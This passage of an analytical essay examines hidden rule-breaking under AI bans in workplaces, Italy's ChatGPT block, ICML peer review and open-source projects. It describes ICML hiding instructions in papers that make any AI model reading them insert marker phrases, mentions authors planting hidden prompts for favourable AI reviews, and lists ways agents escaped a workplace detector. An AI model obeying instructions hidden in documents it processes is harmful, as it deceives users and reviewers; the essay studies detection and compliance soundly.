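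Acemoglu and Jackson therefore suggest that legalising minor misconduct can do more to support serious laws than cracking down on it, which is a different lesson from the one the police drew from broken windows theory. An employer could similarly allow harmless uses of AI so that the staff who rely on them can safely report a leak. The argument depends on people exposing their own conduct when they report someone else, which may not happen if they can report anonymously.

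### When nobody knows how common violation is

Keizer arranged his experiments so that people could hardly miss the graffiti or the firecrackers, and Goerg and colleagues showed participants what someone else had done. Employees can't see each other's private chatbot use, so a widely ignored ban may keep much of its influence as long as each employee thinks most others obey it. If so, hidden violations weaken a rule less than the same number of open ones.

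The earlier calculation can show how large the difference might be. Suppose felt obligation again depends on what others do, but people respond to the compliance rate they believe in instead of the true one. If everyone thinks that 90% of colleagues obey, the obligation they feel is 0.2 × 0.9 and the sanction they expect is 0.4 × 0.9, so 54% obey, which is far more than could be expected if people knew the true rate.

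Now the firm surveys its staff anonymously and publishes the results. Staff lower their estimate of compliance to 54%, and actual compliance falls to 32%. If the firm repeats the survey the next year, compliance falls to 19%. These figures assume that everybody reads and believes the published results, but the library workers changed how they treated a box of pens after only 25 minutes with stories about celebrities.

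Industry surveys of shadow AI can have the same effect on people whose own employer has published nothing. Surveys showing that many violators faced little or no punishment, as PagerDuty's does, may also lead people to expect lighter punishment. Nadler cites a similar warning from the legal scholar Dan Kahan that a well-publicised crackdown on tax evasion can suggest that everyone cheats and so lead more people to do it.

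Publicizing the compliance rate helps a rule when people have overestimated how many others break it. If felt obligation is fixed at 0.2 and staff believe that only 10% of their colleagues comply, 24% will comply. Publishing that figure would raise compliance to about 30%. Staff could make this kind of overestimate in an office where a few enthusiasts talk constantly about their chatbots while everyone else works without them and says nothing.

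A secret violation can also affect the person who commits it. In another experiment by Goerg and colleagues, participants saw an honest or dishonest example, did the dice task themselves and then faced the traffic lights. Those who had seen a dishonest example were more likely to lie, and they then crossed 79% of the red lights, compared with 61% for those who had seen an honest one. When the computer filled in the correct number, so that nobody could lie, both groups crossed 71%. The example affected how often participants crossed on red only when they had the chance to lie first. An employee who breaks an AI ban in private might likewise find the next rule easier to break, even if she believes all her colleagues obey both.

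## Workplace bans and hidden AI use

According to Canale and Soulis's *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), Samsung banned generative AI tools for its staff in 2023 after discovering that employees had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot. JPMorgan Chase and several other large banks restricted ChatGPT the same year. Samsung and JPMorgan later gave staff AI tools of their own, and few employers now seem to forbid AI altogether. In the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), only 6% of employees reported a ban on generative AI, and almost one in five didn't know whether their employer had a policy. Fewer than 7% of American workers who use AI say their workplace discourages it, according to PYMNTS's *Employers Encourage AI at Work, With or Without Guardrails*. Most shadow AI use therefore probably breaks a narrower rule, such as one on which tools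 staff may use or what data they may enter.

### What an employer can detect

Canale and Soulis wrote a program for company-managed Windows laptops that looks for AI agents, software that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions on the user's machine. It doesn't monitor chatbot websites, since the company's web filter can already log visits to them. Every hour it checks which AI tools are present, which have run recently and which programs are connected to an AI service. It never reads prompts or documents, so it can show that someone used an agent but not whether they gave it customer data.

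Commercial agents are easy to find. On one author's computer, Canale and Soulis's program gave the right status for all nine tools on a checklist and found leftover folders from three that were no longer there. A home-made agent, though, may be just a short script with no installation record. Its behaviour doesn't identify it either, since plenty of ordinary software keeps an internet connection open while running commands. In a test with twelve simulated agents and nine harmless programs, two rules that relied on behaviour alone each flagged four of the harmless ones. Canale and Soulis's program, which also checks which service is at the other end of the connection, flagged none of them and caught every agent in at least three runs out of five. However, the test used a single computer, and the scans began seconds after the agents started.

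An hourly scan will often run too late to detect an AI agent. Several AI providers share internet addresses with unrelated services, so the program can recognise them only while Windows has the looked-up name cached. In another test, with agents that kept one connection open, the program recognised none after 295 seconds. An hourly scan therefore has at most an 8% chance (295 / 3,600) of detecting such an agent in a one-hour session.

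These chances add up, though. If someone runs the agent for an hour every working day, the chance of at least one detection is up to 35% a week. The employee in the earlier example gains $50 a week from a forbidden chatbot and would pay $500 to avoid a reprimand. At a 35% weekly chance of detection, she would give up the chatbot even if she risked only the reprimand. On company laptops, a ban on agents may be quite enforceable against people who use agents regularly and make no effort to hide it.

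People who try to avoid detection can do so fairly easily. The program missed an agent that ran for only five seconds, one inside a Linux system running on the same laptop, and one that reached its model through an unfamiliar web address. It also doesn't cover private devices. In PagerDuty's *66% of Office Professionals Have Used AI Tools or Services at Work* (2026), the full report of the survey that Janke presented, half of respondents said they had used personal devices to complete work tasks with AI. The chance of detection therefore depends mostly on which device an employee chooses to use.

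Canale and Soulis's program doesn't block anything, partly because blocking would push more people onto private devices. They also argue that most users mean well and may not know there is a policy. When the program finds an AI agent, it shows a notice that the user has to acknowledge and records the acknowledgement. Such a record might have helped the Beijing insurer that dismissed Ms Wu.

The law also limits how closely employers can monitor employees. In France, an employer may not use a device to collect personal information about employees without telling them first, and firms with at least fifty employees must consult the works council before they start monitoring. The French data protection authority generally considers permanent surveillance excessive. A program that checks for AI use every hour can come close to permanent surveillance even if it never reads a document, because its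 results form a timeline of when each person works with AI.

### What the surveys measured

Most of the evidence on hidden AI use comes from asking workers about it. In April 2026, PagerDuty surveyed 1,250 office professionals who worked outside IT at companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million in Australia, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Of those who had ever used AI for their job, 66% had used AI tools at work "even though they believed they were not allowed under company policies". PagerDuty's press release applied this figure to office professionals in general. If 85% of them had used AI for work, the share of all office professionals would be 56%. Someone who tried a forbidden tool once in 2023 also counts the same as someone who uses one every day.

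Digital Today described the survey's punishment figures as shares of discovered violations, but according to PagerDuty's full report, 53% of everyone who had used AI against the rules received informal feedback as a result, and 48% faced formal consequences. If that is right, employers found out about at least 53% of violators at some point. A 53% chance of being caught over two years of use works out to about 0.7% a week, nearly three times what would deter the employee in the example if she stood to lose $20,000. But if she would receive only the $500 reprimand, her expected penalty is $3.50 a week, against a gain of $50. Many of these companies may therefore be catching people without deterring them. The 53% may also include respondents who counted a reminder sent to the whole office as feedback.

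Of those who broke the rules, 28% also met with disapproval from colleagues (47% in Japan). Forbidden AI use is evidently less private than the example of a chatbot on a personal phone suggests, so social norms may have some influence on it.

In another widely quoted result, 81% of respondents thought executives were held to different standards. The survey's wording was "different rules, or treatment of rules" for leadership, which doesn't specify that leaders have it easier, though most people probably took it that way. Among senior leaders, 78% agreed with the statement. They were also more willing than average to use AI without telling anyone rather than risk a refusal (46%, against 39% of all respondents). Staff who know this have some reason to make Fuller's complaint against the organisation.

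*Why shadow AI is probably happening in your company*, by Section, a company that sells AI training, reports that 43% of knowledge workers use AI "regularly" when their employer bans it, compared with 64% when the employer has no stated position. The word "regularly" is misleading because it includes people who use AI less than once a week, who make up 20% of workers under a ban. About 23% of workers under a ban use AI at least weekly, including nearly 6% who use it daily, compared with at least 33% where the employer has no stated position. Section gives no date or sample size for these figures, though the 2026 edition of *The AI Proficiency Report*, also by Section, covered 5,000 knowledge workers at companies with over 1,000 people in the US, UK and Canada.

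In the largest and most academic of these surveys, a University of Melbourne team and the consulting firm KPMG questioned over 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to the university's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. Of the employees who use AI, 48% had uploaded company information, such as financial or customer data, to a public AI tool. The 48% includes the roughly 14% of AI-using employees who had done so "rarely". Such uploads were most common where the employer banned generative AI (67%), followed by workplaces with a policy to guide its use (56%). The share was 38% among people who didn't know whether there was a policy and 33% where there was none.

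Most of the organisations behind these surveys sell something that a failed ban would make more attractive. PagerDuty sells AI software for running business operations, and its chief technology officer advised executives to redirect employees' enthusiasm into "proven platforms that offer governance and automation at scale". Section concluded that "banning it doesn't work" and recommended training. KPMG advises companies on AI, although the Melbourne researchers designed the study and analysed the data. The sponsors' interests probably influence which numbers become headlines, though they don't make the numbers wrong.

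### Whether bans reduce use

Section's figures suggest selective compliance with bans. Overall use is about a third lower under a ban than where the employer is silent (43% against 64%), and weekly use is lower by a similar proportion (23% against at least 33%). If a ban cuts use by a third, it seems inaccurate to say that "banning it doesn't work".

The bans may cause little of the gap, though, because companies that ban AI differ from companies that don't. Section found the most shadow AI in healthcare and finance, which handle sensitive data, and in retail and food, where fewer people work at desks. If half the workers at firms with bans have jobs in which only 30% would use AI under any policy, and the other half would use it as often as workers at silent firms, then 47% of all workers at firms with bans would use AI if there were no ban. The ban would then account for only four points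 of the 21-point gap.

People working under a ban also have a reason to lie to pollsters, even in an anonymous survey. If one in five users under a ban denied using AI, the true share would be about 54% and the gap would shrink to ten points. Some people wouldn't use AI even if their employer encouraged it. Fortune (2026) reported on a survey of 3,750 executives and employees in 14 countries, conducted for WalkMe, which sells software that helps staff adopt digital tools. In the previous 30 days, 54% had bypassed their company's AI tools and done the work by hand, and another 33% hadn't used AI at all.

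The Melbourne and KPMG figures seem to point the other way, since AI users under a ban were twice as likely to upload sensitive data as those without any policy. Gillespie and her co-authors concluded that outright bans may be ineffective. But the same pattern would appear if bans made careful people stop using AI. The remaining users would be less careful on average, so a larger share of them would upload sensitive data even if none of them had changed how they use AI.

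Suppose a firm of 1,000 people has no AI policy, and 640 of them use AI, including 211 (33% of users) who have uploaded company data. The firm bans AI, and 325 users stop, none of whom had uploaded company data. The remaining 315 include all 211 uploaders, so the share of users who upload rises to 67%. The ban has cut the number of AI users by about half without reducing the leaks. Whether it has failed depends on whether the firm wanted to protect its data or to keep AI out of its work.

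The bans may also have followed the uploads. Samsung imposed its ban because employees had leaked code, and the survey in effect recorded how often people had ever done such things, without separating uploads before a ban from uploads after it. Part of the difference may be a matter of definition, because one of the survey's questions in this group was about using AI in ways that break company policies, which is hard to do at a company without such policies.

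A better test would follow the same employees before and after a ban and compare them with similar employees elsewhere. No employer seems to have published such a comparison, but Italy came close to providing one for a whole country.

### Italy's block on ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023 the Italian data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and it lifted the block in late April after OpenAI responded to them. The order applied to OpenAI, not its users, so an Italian who reached ChatGPT through a foreign connection wasn't disobeying it. The episode can therefore show what happens when a tool becomes harder to reach, but not whether people stop using a tool when told to.

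Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared over 8,000 software developers in Italy, Austria and France who used GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They reported that, among developers who listed an organisation on their profile, Italians published around 50% fewer releases (finished versions of a program that other people can install) in the first two business days after Italy blocked ChatGPT. Their releases then recovered, and their total activity didn't change significantly. Developers who listed no organisation showed no effect.

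The 50% figure is based on a small number of events. Only about 960 of the Italian developers had an affiliation, and about 2.4% of such users, or roughly 23 people, published a release on a typical day. The estimated fall of 1.2 percentage points means that about a dozen fewer people published each day for two days. The drop was statistically significant, but it is much weaker evidence than "output halved" suggests.

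Italians also looked for ways around the block. Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by about 52 points on a scale of 0 to 100 on the first working day, and averaged about 21 points above the expected level that week. Kreitmeir and Raschky had no daily figures on how many people actually used VPNs, but they did have figures for Tor, a network that hides where its users are. The number of Italians connecting through Tor's unlisted entry points, which are harder to block, was about 9% higher than expected over the week, while ordinary Tor use hardly changed. They suggested that developers lost time finding a way around the block and then went back to normal.

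A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced the paper with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which reached a rather different conclusion. It followed over 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and used broader measures of output. Less experienced developers, those who joined GitHub in 2017 or later, became more productive. Their chance of producing anything on a given day rose by 2.4 percentage points, or about 10%, in the first two working days, and the effect then shrank. Experienced developers' overall output did not change systematically, although over four days they became about a fifth less likely to close issues (reports of bugs and other tasks). The fall in releases across all users was now only 0.17 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

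Kreitmeir and Raschky's explanation is that ChatGPT often produced faulty code that beginners struggled to correct, or that it distracted them. Coding tools have improved so much since early 2023 that neither version of the study is a good guide to how much a ban would harm a software company now. The evidence on circumvention is probably less outdated. Kreitmeir and Raschky pointed out that many companies forbid VPNs and Tor on their networks, so people probably got around the block mainly on private devices and at home.

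### Why people hide their AI use

Most people who conceal their use of AI at work are not under a ban. In the study by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, 57% of employees who use AI had at some time presented its output as their own or avoided revealing that they had used it. Only 6% of employees reported a ban, so even if all of them hid their use, they would make up only about a tenth of those who did.

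PagerDuty asked workers who use AI why they might keep it from others. A third mentioned scrutiny from managers, 30% mentioned restrictive policies or the judgement of co-workers, and 29% weren't sure whether their use was allowed. Another 29% said they wouldn't hide it. Canale and Soulis cite a 2024 survey of 31,000 people by Microsoft and LinkedIn, in which 52% of those who used AI at work were reluctant to admit using it for their most important tasks. These people may worry about seeming lazy or easy to replace, or about being given more work if they reveal how much time AI saves them.

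A ban gives employees another reason to hide their AI use and makes the other reasons harder to address. When AI is allowed, an employee who feels embarrassed about using it can find out that her manager doesn't mind, but under a ban she can't raise the subject without confessing. Lifting the ban won't end all hidden use, though. Some people use other tools even when they have an approved one, as the employee at Community Bank did, and 44% of PagerDuty's respondents had used AI to get around the limitations of tools their company had approved.

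### What concealment costs

The most obvious harm is that company data ends up in consumer accounts. According to Section, only 23% of AI users at firms that ban AI or have no position on it have a paid tool. The rest rely on free versions, which tend to offer weaker privacy controls. In PagerDuty's survey, 34% of office professionals had entered customer data into public AI tools, and 31% had entered confidential documents or strategies. If an employee does this secretly, the company can't warn the customers or ask the provider to delete the data.

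Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 study by IBM, which sells security and AI governance software. The study covered organisations that had suffered data breaches, and one in five reported a breach involving shadow AI. Organisations with a lot of shadow AI paid on average $670,000 more per breach than others. This comparison doesn't show that shadow AI caused the difference, because companies that lose track of their AI tools may be badly run in other ways. Only 37% of the organisations had policies to manage AI or detect shadow AI, so the study is mostly about companies with weak or no rules and can't show whether bans make breaches more expensive.

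Taken at face value, the extra cost is still modest for a large employer. If a company has a 5% chance of a breach each year, an additional $670,000 per breach adds an average of $33,500 a year. If 600 of its employees each save work worth $50 a week with forbidden chatbots, the savings come to about $1.5 million over fifty weeks. This comparison suggests why a manager who knows about the chatbot use might prefer not to ask about it. But it leaves out what customers lose, and shadow AI may make breaches more frequent as well as more expensive. It also assumes that the company benefits from the time saved, and an employee who has to hide how quickly she works may keep much of that time for herself.

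The harm from errors is harder to estimate. In the Melbourne and KPMG study, 56% of employees who use AI said it had led them to make mistakes in their work, and 66% had relied on its output without evaluating it. These figures include people who use AI openly, so they don't show that hidden use causes more errors. The more likely problem is that colleagues don't know what to check. Suppose a chatbot puts a serious error into one report in ten. A reviewer who knows where the text came from looks up every source and catches 80% of the errors, while one who thinks a trusted colleague wrote it catches 40%. Concealment then raises the share of reports that go out with a serious error from 2% to 6%.

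People who use AI in secret also can't easily learn from one another. Section tested workers' skills and found that the average shadow user ranked in the 26th percentile for writing prompts, compared with the 34th for users at companies that approve of AI. Those companies are also more likely to provide training and paid tools, so secrecy may explain only part of the difference. But in the Melbourne and KPMG study, employees with AI training were more likely to report careless or inappropriate use than those without it (63% against 46%), and frequency of use didn't fully explain this. Trained employees were also more likely to check AI's output critically, so they may have become both more skilled and more confident about bending the rules. Fortune (2025) reported that only 3.7% of entry-level employees receive substantial AI training, compared with 17.1% of top executives.

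Agents add a cost that chatbots didn't have, because they leave things behind. An employee might ask one to write a script that updates a spreadsheet every night, and the script may keep running after she has changed jobs. Some of these creations call an AI model themselves and can produce further ones. In a simple model by Canale and Soulis, the number of unapproved creations changes each month by a factor of

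1 − δ + σ × φ

before people add any new ones. Here δ is the share that the company retires or people abandon, φ is the share that can create others, and σ is how many each of these creates. If σ × φ is 10% and δ is 5%, the total grows by 5% a month, and doubles in a little over a year, even if nobody deliberately adds anything.

If the company retires 15% a month instead, the total eventually levels off. If every employee used agents and added one new creation every two months, it would settle at ten per employee. Canale and Soulis chose these numbers for illustration, and they know of no measurement of σ, so it isn't clear that any company is close to runaway growth. The model does show why secrecy matters more with agents than with chatbots. A company can deliberately retire only the scripts it knows about, and an employee who built one against the rules has good reason not to mention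 it when she leaves.

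## Bans that depend on honesty in peer review and open-source software

Unlike employers, which can inspect their own laptops, conferences that ban AI in peer review mostly have to take people's word that they obeyed. The same is true of open-source projects that ban AI, whose code anyone may read and offer to improve.

The most informative case is the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences, which review full papers as journals do in other fields. ICML received 24,661 papers in 2026, nearly four times as many as in 2023, and almost 18,000 people reviewed them. In 2025 it had banned all AI use by reviewers. In 2026 it kept that ban for some reviewers and let the others use AI to understand a paper or polish their own writing, but not to judge the paper or draft the review.

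Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*, explained on behalf of the organisers that researchers were too divided for a single rule. Of the 74 past reviewers who answered a survey, about 40% strongly preferred a ban and about 30% strongly preferred the permissive policy. The organisers hoped that people who had opted in to the ban would be more likely to follow it. They also admitted that they couldn't realistically enforce parts of the permissive policy, such as a requirement to use only AI services that don't train on the papers. They would trust reviewers to follow those parts, just as they had always trusted them to keep papers confidential.

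*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026), which several of the organisers co-wrote, reports that 16% of the reviewers asked preferred the ban, 34% preferred the permissive policy and 50% would accept either. Nobody who preferred the permissive policy ended up under the ban, but most of those who would accept either did, and they made up about two-thirds of the people it covered. Another 486 reviewers joined late and had to accept the ban.

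### What the hidden marker caught

Before sending out the papers, ICML's organisers hid instructions in each file that told any AI model reading it to include two particular phrases in its review. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that they found both phrases in 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI. They deleted those reviews and dismissed 51 reviewers who had more than half of their reviews flagged. Authors who submit a paper to ICML must nominate one of the paper's authors as a reviewer, and 398 of the 506 were reviewing for this reason. ICML rejected the 497 papers whose authors had nominated them.

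The organisers designed the marker to make false accusations extremely unlikely. They drew the two phrases for each paper at random from a list of 170,000, which gives about 14 billion possible pairs. If a reviewer's own prose happened to contain ten phrases from the list, these would form 45 pairs, and the chance that one of them was the pair drawn for that paper would be about 1 in 320 million. Even if all of the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban contained ten such phrases, the chance of any false match would be about 1 in 6,000. The organisers put the real figure at 1 in 10,000. Someone also read every flagged review, in case the reviewer had noticed the hidden text and mentioned it.

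Rao, Kumar and Lakkaraju (2025) introduced the method in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* and pointed out that it requires no assumptions about how people write. An ordinary AI-text detector has no such guarantee. If it wrongly flagged one human review in a thousand, it could produce about 50 false accusations at this scale.

The method that gave the organisers this certainty missed most violations. In their announcement, they described the 795 reviews as about 1% of all reviews, a total that included those written under the permissive policy. They didn't say how many reviews the ban covered, but Kim and colleagues later reported that number, which raises the share to 1.5%. Even this is a lower bound, because the marker mainly caught people who gave a paper to a chatbot and copied its answer. A reviewer who wrote her own assessment and then asked a chatbot to improve the English broke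 the same rule without leaving a marker. AI models also sometimes failed to follow the hidden instructions, although most followed them over 80% of the time in tests shortly before the submission deadline.

### How many reviewers broke the ban

In July 2026, Kim and colleagues ran an anonymous survey of ICML reviewers. Of the 732 who said they had been under the ban, 22.5% admitted using AI. ICML's review form had required reviewers to confirm that they had followed their assigned policy, so those who had used it presumably lied on the form. The true figure is probably higher, because the survey excluded everyone ICML had caught, and the most highly rated reviewers were more likely to answer. Adjusting for reviewers' ratings raised the figure only to 23.3%, but this can't correct for people who lied or didn't respond.

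The reviews themselves suggest a much higher rate. Kim and colleagues ran a sample through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector. Of the reviews written under the ban, it classified 59% as human-written when the reviewer had preferred the ban and 47% when the reviewer had been willing to accept either policy. If Pangram is right, 41% of the first group's reviews and 53% of the second group's contained AI-written text.

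Pangram probably isn't badly wrong about this. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) tested it on reviews from 2017 or earlier, before chatbots could have written them, and Pangram flagged none of the fully human ones. That result may overstate its accuracy, since Pangram's developers may have trained it on the same reviews. When Saha and colleagues had AI models polish human reviews, Pangram labelled 3.1% of them as fully AI-generated. A conference that allows polishing can't accept that error rate. NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, had over 75,000 reviews in 2025, and a 3% error rate on that many would mean more than 2,250 wrongful accusations. Saha and colleagues also doubt Pangram's widely reported claim that AI wrote 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026, a third such conference, because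 the figure probably includes reviews that people wrote with some AI help.

The same error matters less at ICML, where the ban also covered polishing, so any AI-written text in a review was evidence of a violation. The one exception was for ordinary spelling and grammar checkers, which reviewers could use even if they contained a language model. This exception might explain part of the gap between Pangram's figures and the survey.

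If the true violation rate lies between the survey's estimate of a fifth and Pangram's estimate of half, the marker was a stronger threat than the 1.5% figure suggests. Roughly 11,000 reviewers were under the ban. The survey implies that about 2,900 of them broke it, including those who were caught. The marker caught 506, which is 18% of the violators on the survey's estimate and 9% if half of the reviewers broke the ban.

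A paper at ICML had about a 27% chance of acceptance. Suppose an author would do 200 extra hours of work to get a paper accepted. If ICML rejects it because she broke the ban, she loses a chance worth about 53 hours of work to her. At a detection probability of 9% to 18%, her expected loss is about 5 to 10 hours, while using AI might save her 10 hours, two on each of five reviews. So the threat may have been close to enough to deter the average violator. But the risk varied widely among violators, as it does between lawyers who check a chatbot's citations and those who don't. Reviewers who copied an AI's review bore most of the risk, and those who only polished their prose bore almost none.

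### What the ban changed

ICML also ran an experiment on reviewers who would accept either policy and whose assigned papers all allowed the permissive one. The organisers randomly assigned 1,008 of them to the ban and 912 to the permissive policy. Kim and colleagues then ran 500 reviews from each group through Pangram, which classified 48% of reviews under the ban as human-written, compared with 35% under the permissive policy. The ban therefore cut the share of reviews with AI-written text by a fifth, from about 65% to 52%.

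This is much better evidence than the workplace surveys because these reviewers were assigned to the ban at random. It shows that a ban can change what people do in private even when most violators escape detection. But it doesn't isolate an expressive effect, because the ban came with a threat to reject the reviewer's own papers and the marker was public knowledge for almost all of the review period. Of the reviewers who said in the survey that they hadn't used AI and explained why, 62% mentioned complying with the policy. Some of them may have respected the rule, and others may have feared the penalty.

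The marker's results weakly suggest that fear played some part. The marker flagged 2.9% of reviews under the permissive policy, where the organisers took no action, and 1.5% under the ban. Copying from a chatbot was therefore about half as common under the ban. This was a larger proportional drop than Pangram found for AI text in general, as one would expect if the threat mainly deterred careless use. But most reviewers in this comparison had chosen their policy, so those under the ban might have copied less anyway.

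The ban made almost no difference to the conference's decisions. Papers that ICML randomly moved to the ban had nearly the same scores and acceptance rate as papers that stayed under the permissive policy. Their reviews were about 7% shorter, and the senior researchers who oversee reviewers rated them slightly lower, by 0.08 on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. When Kim and colleagues compared reviews of the same paper by reviewers randomly assigned to each policy, this difference in ratings disappeared. They caution that AI-assisted reviews may look better than they are. Since about half of the reviews under the ban contained AI-written text, the experiment can't show what would have happened if no reviewers had used AI.

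Reviewers also broke the permissive policy. In the survey, 36.5% of those under it admitted at least one use it expressly forbade, such as asking AI to identify a paper's strengths and weaknesses. Many reviewers blamed their workload or said they hadn't known which uses were allowed. Some respondents favoured a total ban because they thought that, without a reliable way to enforce limits on particular uses, any permitted use would gradually expand until AI was writing the whole review. Others argued that unenforceable restrictions "punish honest reviewers while doing nothing about bad actors".

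### AI use at other conferences and journals

The publisher Frontiers surveyed 1,645 researchers in 2025 and found that 53% of reviewers used AI tools (*Most peer reviewers now use AI, and publishing policy must keep pace*, 2025). In the same survey, the figure was 77% in China, 46% in Europe and 31% in North America (NISO, *New Report Highlights Growth in Use of AI by Peer Reviewers*, 2026). In IOP Publishing's survey of physical scientists, 32% had used generative AI in reviewing (*AI and Peer Review 2025*, 2025).

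These surveys can't show how many reviewers broke a rule, because publishers' rules differ and the questions covered everything from correcting grammar to drafting a report. IOP Publishing correctly concluded that "current policies are not preventing widespread use", but the policies may still have reduced it. At ICML, about half of the reviews under the ban contained AI-written text, yet the ban had a measurable effect. Without the randomly chosen comparison group, an observer would probably have concluded that the ban had failed.

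Many authors care how a review was written even if AI doesn't change the verdict. In IOP's survey, 57% said they would be unhappy if a reviewer used generative AI to write a report on their manuscript. This is a reason for a ban, but it can't be measured by scores and acceptance rates.

### Objections to hidden markers

NeurIPS hid similar instructions in the papers it sent to reviewers in 2026, and some reviewers objected. In The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, the computer scientist Sören Auer said that a trap which presumes bad faith damages the relationship on which reviewing depends. When Auer found the conference's instructions in a paper, he wrongly assumed its authors had planted them to get a favourable review from AI, a known tactic, and initially rejected the paper. He withdrew the accusation after seeing the same text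 in a second paper. ICML's calculation of 1 in 10,000 covers false accusations against reviewers, not authors.

Others object to the penalties. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* warns that a reviewer who breaks the AI policy may have all of their submissions rejected, whatever their merit. Many co-authors of the 497 rejected papers had presumably done nothing wrong. One critic quoted in Nature's *Major conference catches illicit AI use* said the rejections would demotivate reviewers and lead them to avoid the ban. If he is right, conferences could run short of people willing to review without AI. Sara Atito, who reviewed for NeurIPS, told The Transmitter that organisers blame reviewers too much because they are the most visible part of a system with larger problems.

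Nihar Shah, who led ICML's effort, said that researchers had expressed "overwhelming support" because they were tired of receiving reviews copied from a chatbot. Supporters may have been more likely to write to him than people who felt ashamed or afraid, but they have a strong argument, because without checks a reviewer who copies an AI's answer is treated the same as one who keeps her promise. The effect on people who obey only if others do is harder to predict. They may feel reassured that ICML punishes violations, or they may learn from the announcement that hundreds of their colleagues had broken their word.

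### Statements of principle in open-source projects

Open-source maintainers have disagreed more openly about the purpose of a rule they can't enforce. In *RFC*, a February request for comments from fellow developers, Michał Górny (2024) proposed that Gentoo, a volunteer-run version of the Linux operating system, ban contributions made with AI. He argued that AI models might reproduce code that Gentoo had no right to use, that they produced plausible nonsense, and that the companies behind them wasted energy and harmed workers.

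Most of the early replies supported him. Sam James worried that the ban was "slightly performative", since Gentoo couldn't enforce it and would have to rely on honesty, but added that this was no reason not to try. In his answer to James, *Re*, Górny (2024) agreed that reliable detection wasn't feasible and said he wouldn't want to hunt for violations even if it were. He said the point was "to make a statement" that Gentoo didn't want such contributions and to ask people kindly not to send them.

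On those terms, the ban can't fail for lack of enforcement. A statement that Gentoo doesn't want AI-generated code remains true even if somebody secretly submits some. But Górny also hoped to list "made by real people" among Gentoo's advantages, and that claim would be false if enough contributors ignored the ban. Users might choose Gentoo for this reason, but nobody could check whether the claim was true.

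Rich Freeman thought Gentoo didn't need a new rule. Contributors already signed a certificate that they had the right to submit their work, and they were responsible for its quality whether they had copied it from an AI or from a random website. He also warned against taking ethical stands that only most of the community shared, because if each one drove away 10% of contributors, few would eventually be left. Freeman's argument is strongest on quality, since bad code is a problem whoever wrote it. It is weaker on copyright, because someone who pastes in a chatbot's answer may not know that it reproduces another person's code.

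Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, made a harsher version of the argument in January 2026. Developers of the kernel, the core of the operating system, were drafting guidelines for contributions made with automated tools, and some wanted these to address "AI slop", or low-quality machine-written patches. In *Re*, an email to the other developers, Torvalds (2026) replied that people who submit slop would never label it as such. He wrote that documentation is for "good actors" and that pretending otherwise was "pointless posturing". He didn't want the kernel's documents to take a side for or against AI, and preferred to call it just a tool.

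Torvalds is probably right that written rules won't stop people who don't care about them, and Górny never claimed that they would. He addressed his request to the same good actors, who may not know what a project wants until somebody tells them. The two disagree over whether it is worth asking such people to avoid AI. Torvalds sees no reason to because, unlike Górny, he doesn't object to AI in itself.

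Lorenzo Stoakes, a kernel engineer at Oracle, wanted a rule for more practical reasons. According to PC Gamer's *There is \*zero\* point in talking about AI slop*, he wanted a document that maintainers could cite when they rejected patches. Maintainers can reject bad code without an AI rule, but citing one may shorten the argument that follows, even if nobody obeys the rule. If a maintainer rejects 20 bad patches a week, and linking to the policy cuts the time she spends explaining each rejection from 15 minutes to two, she saves more than four hours a week. Stoakes also feared that if the press reported that the kernel accepted AI patches, many more would arrive. Even an unenforced rule could address this concern, which was about what outsiders would infer from the lack of one.

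### What the studies of project policies counted

Few projects have gone as far as Górny proposed. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) found AI policies in only 245 of the 2,000 most popular projects on GitHub, and added 36 from other well-known projects and organisations. Of these 281 policies, 14.9% forbid AI-generated code and 83.3% permit or encourage it, usually on condition that a person understands and checks the work. The Linux kernel is among those that permit it. More policies (27.8%) forbid AI in comments and discussions than in code.

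*AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026), an earlier study of 118 policies, found that 22% discouraged the use of AI. "Discouraged" is a broader category than "forbidden". It included the social network Mastodon, which said only that it generally didn't encourage AI-assisted contributions. The two figures therefore don't show that projects are dropping their bans.

The researchers in both studies read the policies but did not test whether contributors followed them, so a strict ban counts the same whether everyone or nobody obeys it. Hora and colleagues recorded how projects say they will respond to low-quality AI contributions. Nearly half of the measures they found were quick rejection, and another fifth were banning or blocking the user. A maintainer doesn't need proof of AI use to reject a contribution, which makes the rule easier to apply than a ban on AI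 use by reviewers. It also means that an honest beginner may have code rejected without a proper explanation merely because it looks machine-written.

The harm from hidden violations depends on why a project bans AI. *You can contribute if you* (2026) reports that some projects cite the quality of AI-generated code and the work of checking it, while 16 cite legal uncertainty over copyright and eight object on ethical grounds. If quality is the only worry, a contributor who secretly uses AI but tests the result thoroughly does little harm. If the worry is copyright, testing doesn't help, and the project may unknowingly distribute code it has no right to use. Better AI tools or clearer law could lead projects to reconsider bans based on practical concerns, but probably not bans based on ethics.

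### Who bears the cost of obeying

Honest reviewers mostly lose time under a ban. Of the ICML reviewers who used AI, 76% said it reduced the time they spent, while 12.5% said it increased it. If AI saves two hours on each of five reviews, a reviewer who obeys the ban spends ten hours more than one who violates it. The burden is probably heaviest for people who write in a second language. In the organisers' 2025 surveys, about 40% of respondents said they would be hampered without AI's help in writing and might stop reviewing.

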